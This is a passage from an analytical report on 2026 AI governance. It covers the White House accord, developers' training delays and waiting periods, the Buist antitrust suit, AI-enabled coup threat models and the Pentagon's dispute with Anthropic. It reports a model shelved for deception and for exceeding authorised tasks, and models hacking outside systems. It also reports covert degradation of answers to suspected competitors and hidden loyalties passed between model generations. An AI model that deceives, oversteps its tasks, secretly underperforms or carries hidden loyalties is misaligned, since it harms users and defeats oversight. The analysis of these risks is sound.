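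None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Zuckerberg and Huang could sign without giving up their objections to a slowdown. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres that the leading developers use, did not sign.

The accord has no legal force, but it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to trust the technology (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

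In early October Trump named four officials to lead an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own safety standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). This could give the three companies' project some official standing after all.

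The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
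| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is complying |

A company could meet every one of these deadlines without delaying any model. The auditors have no set date for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor. Each company also hires its own auditor, and an auditor that depends on the fee has some reason to be lenient.

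### What the firms released and what they held back

OpenAI made the first visible sacrifice. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November.

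OpenAI seems to have lost little by waiting. In late October it was just behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, and it fell to third when Google overtook them both. In November Anthropic regained first place and GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI back in second. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 would have scored, so the loss may have been larger. Many customers would not have wanted GPT-6.1, because a business that gives an AI system access to its accounts cares a lot about whether the system exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to hold it back.

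Google sped up its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November, and its score on the index rose from 50 to 61. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction two months earlier. Google broke no promise, because it had agreed to help build a standards body, not to release fewer models. The four releases also don't necessarily mean that its research sped up, because a developer can train several models together and release them one at a time. But Google showed no public sign of slowing down, and it gained more ground than anyone else that autumn.

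Anthropic's main steps came later. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed new laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He also said Anthropic had already delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

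Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety were not good enough by January. Staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic was back in first place on the index when he announced this, but the delayed model would not have been ready by then anyway, so any loss of the lead from waiting will only show up in 2027.

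### How much time the delays gain

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's (2026) model, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland, an AI forecaster who favours an immediate pause in AI research, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

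Amodei is talking about when a particular model starts training, and a late product can badly hurt a company in a close race. Lifland is asking when AI will become dangerous, and Anthropic's researchers did not stop work in November, since they could go on improving methods for the model they would train in January. If capability doubles every three months, a rival that progressed for six weeks while Anthropic stood still would gain a factor of about 1.4. A three-day setback would give the rival about 2%.

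Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a law that would make this waiting period 60 to 90 days at first. The idea is cleverer than the number of days suggests, because a fixed wait slows AI down more as AI speeds up. If each model is needed to build the next, and building one takes *T* days, then a wait of *w* days reduces the pace of progress to

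T / (T + w)

of what it would have been. For example:

| Time to build each model | Pace with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |

At 2026 speeds, a 14-day wait would hardly be noticeable. If AI systems could build their successors in a week, the same wait would slow progress by two thirds. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would limit progress to 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six.

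The formula exaggerates the effect, because older models and human researchers can carry on during the wait. Allowing for this, Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months and about three and a half to five months, respectively. Each figure is the middle of a very wide range.

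Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of models will come before humans lose control and that no progress happens during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. He also complains that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Even that longer wait, which Amodei recommends, falls short of Amodei's own standard. In September Amodei thought that a year or two more could greatly reduce the danger, but on Lifland's estimates the longer wait would gain less than half a year.

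The promise is small but has some value, because Anthropic will learn whether a waiting period is workable. That would matter if a government later imposed a 90-day wait on everybody. The promise also has a loophole, since Anthropic itself would presumably decide which models advance the frontier.

### Whether this was restraint

A delay is good evidence of restraint only if a company that intended to race would not have chosen it. By that standard, fixing 18,000 security problems is weak evidence, because any developer wants to stop competitors and spies from stealing its models. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is somewhat better evidence. The best evidence is probably Anthropic's decision to keep new models from its own researchers for two weeks, because it gives up an advantage that customers and investors would never have seen.

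Giving METR access also counts in Anthropic's favour. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have avoided an evaluator that might embarrass it, and METR did embarrass Anthropic by finding that its public risk report understated how fast it was improving. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and the account of the delays rests mostly on Amodei's word. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if a developer described an ordinary scheduling problem as a safety delay.

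Both companies were also trying to raise money. In its prospectus, which leaked in September, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company went public in November at $83 a share, and the price fell below that before recovering to about $99 on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not panic, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of the delay's cost. OpenAI postponed its own offering until it could make "confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

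No firm is known to have punished another for going too fast. The firms had not agreed on a limit, so Google's run of releases wasn't cheating. Even if it had been, Anthropic could have done little, because it rents much of its compute from Google. A price cartel can threaten a member that cheats with a price war, but AI developers could only punish a fast rival in the same way by releasing better models, which they were already trying to do.

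These events suggest that some holders of advanced AI will make modest sacrifices for safety, at least while they are ahead or nearly level. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly restrained themselves, by amounts they chose, so the events are not yet evidence that holders will restrain one another.

Much of the pressure on the firms came from their own employees, who signed the July statement and in a few cases resigned. Amodei says good practices also spread through employees. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism works because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. If AI takes over most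 of the research, as all of these companies expect, a resignation like Coxon's will harm an AI firm much less.

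## Whether coordination among AI firms is a cartel

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the firms of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, much the same charge the head of Cohere has made. The case raises the question, unsettled in American law, of whether competitors may agree to improve their products more slowly because they think speed is dangerous.

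### Slower improvement as a restriction of output

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They are seeking a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times any loss they can prove).

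An ordinary cartel sells less so that it can charge more. In the plaintiffs' theory, AI firms limit quality instead of quantity. Suppose a $20 subscription doubles in capability every six months. After 18 months it is eight times as capable, so the subscriber pays $2.50 for the capability that used to cost $20. If doubling takes nine months instead, the subscription is only four times as capable and the same capability costs $5. The subscription still costs $20, but customers pay twice as much for the same capability as they would have with faster progress.

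Competition authorities have treated agreements to hold back technology as cartels. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

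Those agreements left the public breathing dirtier air, whereas the AI firms say they want to protect the public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint does not allege that the firms' safety concerns are fake. That omission may not weaken the case, because a good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Some agreements, such as price-fixing and dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*. Courts condemn them without asking what effect they had, because they almost never help anyone except the firms that make them. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement seriously harmed competition. The defendants can reply that it also helped competition, for instance by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. The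 plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

The choice between these legal tests could decide the case. Lawfare, a legal publication, counts a coordinated pause among frontier developers as a hard case. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) notes that a joint refusal to produce something is usually illegal per se. Courts are more lenient if a restriction is *ancillary*, meaning subordinate to a legitimate joint project. If three firms built a shared test for dangerous models, a promise not to release a model before testing it might qualify. A promise only to train models more slowly probably would not, because it wouldn't support a joint project.

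Even under the rule of reason, the firms would face the precedent of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to put too little work into their designs, and that badly designed structures could kill people. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. It held that Congress had chosen competition, so defendants could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

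The argument for pacing has the same structure, since it rests on the claim that competition makes developers move faster than is safe. The race model described earlier shows how this could be true, but a court might still refuse to consider it.

The 1978 ruling does leave some room for safety standards, because the Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, and the society's rule was about price. The 2021 paper suggests that a professional body for AI engineers could adopt an ethical standard against building unsafe AI. It describes a plausible argument for judging such a standard under the rule of reason, but does not predict that the standard would survive. A rule about how engineers build AI is easier to defend than one about how fast they build it. Firms could also argue that safety checks make customers more willing to buy. They would find it harder to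 persuade a court to count benefits to people who never buy AI, such as the patients of a hospital that avoids a cyberattack.

### Proof of agreement and of harm

Competitors often do the same thing without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the case because each company had its own reasons to stay out. The Buist plaintiffs therefore need facts that point to an agreement.

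The plaintiffs take almost all of their facts from public statements and press reports. They allege in their complaint that the firms' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The alleged proposal was Amodei's essay. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In the essay, Amodei also wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the plaintiffs treat as proof that he knew the legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and they treat his reply as proof that the firms went ahead anyway. The day after Altman's reply, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

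Lehane's statement is the strongest of this evidence because it concerns joint work and not just shared opinions. But firms can design a common test for biological risks without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. No public statement named a maximum rate of progress, so a judge would struggle to define what an injunction should forbid. Google's run of releases that autumn would also be odd if it had agreed to slow down. The case against SpaceXAI looks even weaker, since Musk did little more in public than endorse the essay. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary credited to ChatGPT, makes a similar point about SpaceXAI and predicts that internal evidence will be decisive.

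If the court doesn't dismiss the case, the plaintiffs can demand emails, meeting records and release schedules. They might then learn more about the firms' dealings than any firm has volunteered, although courts usually let companies keep trade secrets sealed.

Harm is even harder to prove than agreement. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have harmed them much. They would also have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement. If the agreement held every model back by three days while capability was doubling every six months, subscribers would have about 1.1% less capability. That would be worth about 23 cents a month on a $20 subscription, if they value capability in proportion to price. The loss is small for each subscriber, but trebled damages for 20 million subscribers would come to roughly $160 million a year. An injunction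 would worry the firms more, because the plaintiffs can get one by showing that harm is likely, without calculating past losses.

Later events could strengthen the plaintiffs' case. Anthropic may lawfully delay its own training. But it is also willing to wait longer before using new models for research if its competitors do too, which is close to an offer. If they accepted, the plaintiffs would have the specific term their case lacks. No ruling had been reported by early December.

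### The request for an exemption

The firms want legal protection before they agree on anything more specific. Fortune reported in July that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

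Some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted any exemption when the Buist plaintiffs sued.

The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for a narrow waiver. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, questioned whether firms that wanted an exemption were sincere in asking for more safety regulation (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual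 Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Firms can consistently want both a law and an antitrust exemption, because a law can take years to pass and an exemption could let them coordinate until then. But firms that got both could first write a standard among themselves and then ask Congress to impose it on everyone else.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. They don't oppose safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until the federal government offers better leadership. Others argue that fear of lawsuits already prevents useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear may deter even joint testing and information sharing that clearly benefit the public. The International Center for Law & Economics points to the tests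 that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, which covered only released models. It also quotes Anthropic's view that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

This evidence is thin, because neither company would have been eager to show a competitor its unreleased models, whatever the law said, and the three leaders worked together for weeks in 2026 without an exemption. The fear is more credible for a speed limit, which looks much more like restricting output than a shared test does. So the firms need legal protection mainly for the speed limit, the part of their plan that outsiders have most reason to examine closely.

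The government is responsible for some of the uncertainty. The Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included safe harbours, and in February 2026 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on new guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urges the agencies to keep the main themes of the old guidelines in any new ones. Restoring the old safe harbour would not help the leading developers much, because it generally covered firms with no more than 20% of a market between them and never covered agreements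 that were illegal per se.

Antitrust experts mostly agree with the administration in opposing an exemption, but not in leaving firms to guess what the law allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven replies from a panel asked about the question in November. Six of the experts oppose an exemption by Congress, and the seventh would accept either an exemption or official guidance. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but that guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* case and partly because the same might then have to be done for every other social goal. A third thought developers' incentives had already proved inadequate and wanted direct regulation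 instead of private coordination.

### Alternatives to an exemption

Frontier developers have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver implies, according to the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Existing law offers several kinds of protection:

| Route | Who has to act | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| New exemption | Congress | As much as Congress chooses |
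| Business review letter | Justice Department | None |
| Registered standards body | The body notifies both agencies | Rule of reason and no treble damages for the body, but not for its members |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President and Attorney General | A defence for conduct within the agreement |

A firm can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the department answers in a *business review letter*. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information between power companies, noting that the plan ruled out discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI firms could probably get a similar letter for sharing reports of hacking incidents. They could hardly get one for an agreement on pacing, which would involve the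 discussion of future product innovation that the power companies' plan ruled out.

Standards bodies write rules openly and can admit outsiders, but members can still capture them. The US fire-safety association considered approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring, which would have competed with steel. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390 after steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable, even though plastic pipe raised real safety questions. Three AI developers could control a standards body without recruiting voters if they had written its rules on who could vote.

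The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, offers something close to the waiver that Amodei wanted. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors for national security purposes and gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and an agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Such an agreement would suit outsiders better than a permanent exemption, because a public authority could end it. But it requires an administration that wants firms to slow down, and the White House accord provided only for monitoring and checks. The accord also gives the firms no antitrust immunity. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that encouragement from officials did not excuse price-fixing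 by oil companies.

### Who gets shut out

A legal safety measure can still keep competitors out, most simply through compliance costs. Testing for dangerous abilities benefits everyone, but it costs a small developer about as much as a large one. If testing costs $20 million per model, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion training run and doubles the cost of a $20 million one. Something similar happened after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors soon afterwards, while Google's relative share of that market rose.

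Lawmakers can avoid much of this effect. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Newcomers at the frontier also face bigger obstacles than testing. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, as Konwinski points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, and enough compute is hard to get at any price. The safety benefit therefore probably outweighs the exclusion caused by compliance costs, provided that small developers are exempt.

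Limits on open-weight models would do more damage, because these models are the main alternative for anyone who doesn't want to depend on an AI holder. The safety reason for such limits is also stronger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The working attacks that GLM 5.3 built on Firefox show that the danger is real. Neither the accord nor the firms' public promises ban open-weight models, but a standard could do so indirectly, for instance by requiring developers to monitor all use of a model, which no open-weight developer could do. The fairest limit would apply only to models above a measured level of danger. A rule that excluded every open-weight model, including weak ones, would be good evidence that the people who wrote it cared more about limiting competition than about safety.

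Selective access is the hardest case to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them, and Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws. But the selected organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which got early use of the strongest model while smaller companies waited.

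Anthropic would hardly have included Google if it had wanted to weaken its closest competitors. But including Google doesn't rule out a club of large firms that share their best tools with each other. Anthropic's public release of a model of the same class, with safeguards, about two months later is better evidence for the safety explanation. That explanation would be harder to believe if the wait grew to a year or more.

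Konwinski, a computer scientist, objects to private firms deciding such things at all. Under one of Anthropic's policies, its models could give worse answers, without telling the user, when the user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Its main purpose does seem to have been to exclude competitors, since training a competing model doesn't in itself make someone dangerous. Anthropic could reply that it needs some defence against distillation, but that is mainly a commercial reason, and it doesn't explain why users shouldn't be told. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with frontier-scale compute, partly so that more people can find mistakes in safety work.

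Ties between developers and their suppliers have the least to do with safety. These deals exist because developers need money and chips, though a cloud company could in principle cut off a reckless developer. In *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation*, ChatGPT subscribers alleged that Microsoft used an exclusive supply deal to restrict OpenAI's compute. They claimed that, during a price war in February 2025, this kept ChatGPT's prices 100 to 200 times as high as competitors' for the same amount of text. The judge dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* reports similar worries about the $100 billion partnership that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in 2025.

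A stake in a competitor can also reduce a firm's incentive to undercut it. Under the cartel condition, two equal firms each need a *d* of at least 0.50 to keep prices high. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, it would lose a tenth of whatever profit it took from Anthropic, and its own threshold would fall to 0.45. Anthropic's threshold would stay at 0.50, so a one-way stake would not by itself make collusion possible where it wasn't before, but mutual stakes would. So far, suppliers seem more eager to sell to rivals than to withhold supply from them. That is weak protection for a newcomer, because the largest developers may have already reserved the supply.

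### What antitrust law cannot reach

Antitrust law protects people as buyers and sellers. It can stop AI firms from fixing prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to hold back products, and private plaintiffs can enforce it even when the government prefers not to. But it does little to limit what the same firms do together in politics.

In the 1950s a group of American railroads ran a publicity campaign, partly through front organisations, for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not apply, because people may petition their government together even if they hope to destroy a competitor. The Buist plaintiffs accept this and say they do not object to AI firms asking for regulation or an exemption. So if the leading developers jointly persuaded Congress to require a licence that only they could obtain, their competitors would probably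 have no antitrust claim, even though the licence could exclude them more thoroughly than any private agreement.

Antitrust law also does not protect people from what AI firms sell to a government. If four developers all sold a government tools to monitor its opponents and competed honestly on price, the customer would be the government rather than the people it monitored, and the government would have no complaint.

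The law could be harder on firms that agreed to refuse work. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, DC who defended poor people agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, although the lawyers said better pay would improve their clients' defence. If AI firms agreed not to help a government spy on citizens unlawfully, that government could accuse them of a boycott too. They would have a better defence than the lawyers because they would not be asking for money. The law is unsettled, but each firm can still refuse on its own.

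## Whether AI firms can hold a government to legal limits

Officials who want to break the law usually need help, and some of the people they ask will refuse. If AI takes over more of a government's work, the companies that supply the AI may be the ones left to refuse. Anthropic refused two military uses of its models in early 2026, and the US government responded by trying to cut it off from much of its business.

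### Coups without accomplices

A coup today needs soldiers to carry it out and other soldiers to stand aside. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. For example, a head of state might push the army to deploy robots quickly during a crisis. The developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without settling what they should do when the two conflict. Nobody has to be planning a coup at that point, but years later a leader could give an illegal order and the robots could carry it out.

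AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. If a company had automated its research, its chief executive could tell the AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including the systems that the army eventually buys. As an earlier section explained, nobody has a reliable test for hidden loyalties.

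The third danger is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If only a small group had superhuman hacking ability, it might seize control of an army's robots without having built any. It might also use AI to plan a slower takeover by legal means, for instance by finding gaps in the constitution.

All three dangers require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to rely heavily on it. By late 2026 no army had replaced its soldiers with AI.

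### Why several suppliers may not be enough

Forethought mainly proposes spreading access and oversight among several parties. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with independent groups and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

How much this helps depends on how many suppliers a plotter needs. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's robots, and each has a 20% chance of going along with an illegal order:

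| Suppliers the plotter needs | Chance of getting them if each decides independently | Chance if all four decide together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 20% |
| Two | 18% | 20% |
| Three | 3% | 20% |
| All four | 0.2% | 20% |

With a single supplier, the chance of a coup would be 20%. Four suppliers would make a coup much less likely if the plotter needs three or four of them, but almost three times as likely if one is enough. One may well be enough, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Having several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the robots from suppliers that refuse to take part would resist the coup.

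If all four suppliers always make the same decision, having four is no safer than having one. This could happen without a conspiracy. They might all sign the same contract and accept the same government lawyer's opinion, or each might go along because the others had. An agreement to refuse would reduce the chance that any of them complies to zero, as long as everyone kept to it.

Forethought hopes that powerful people will support safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win a struggle for control. This is a good argument as long as they remain uncertain. A president who expects to command the army's AI, or a company that expects to be the president's favourite supplier, has less reason to accept limits on that AI. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power. It has more confidence in limits that developers build into the technology, because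 a leader could not remove those without help.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

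Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. For two years the department did not treat these terms as a security risk. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

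That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not anticipated how AI could be used for surveillance. For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant. An analyst can use such data to follow a few people, but an AI system could use it to compile a file on nearly everyone.

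On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

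Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the heaviest users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws.

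The ban on commercial dealings was potentially the most damaging measure. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* noted that the ban would have stopped a company that used Claude to run a customer-service chatbot from being a defence contractor. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its compute and also sell services to the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A government can therefore hurt an AI developer through its suppliers even if the developer doesn't need government contracts.

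Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

In a four-page memo justifying the designation, the department warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Hegseth complained of a veto, but Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would probably not have found out if the department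 had broken them.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to the two designations had to go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

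Some of her best evidence came from the government's conduct. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. These actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

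The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed military needs in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

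On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

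| Government measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Designation under a military procurement law | Struck down by Judge Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 supply chain security law | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

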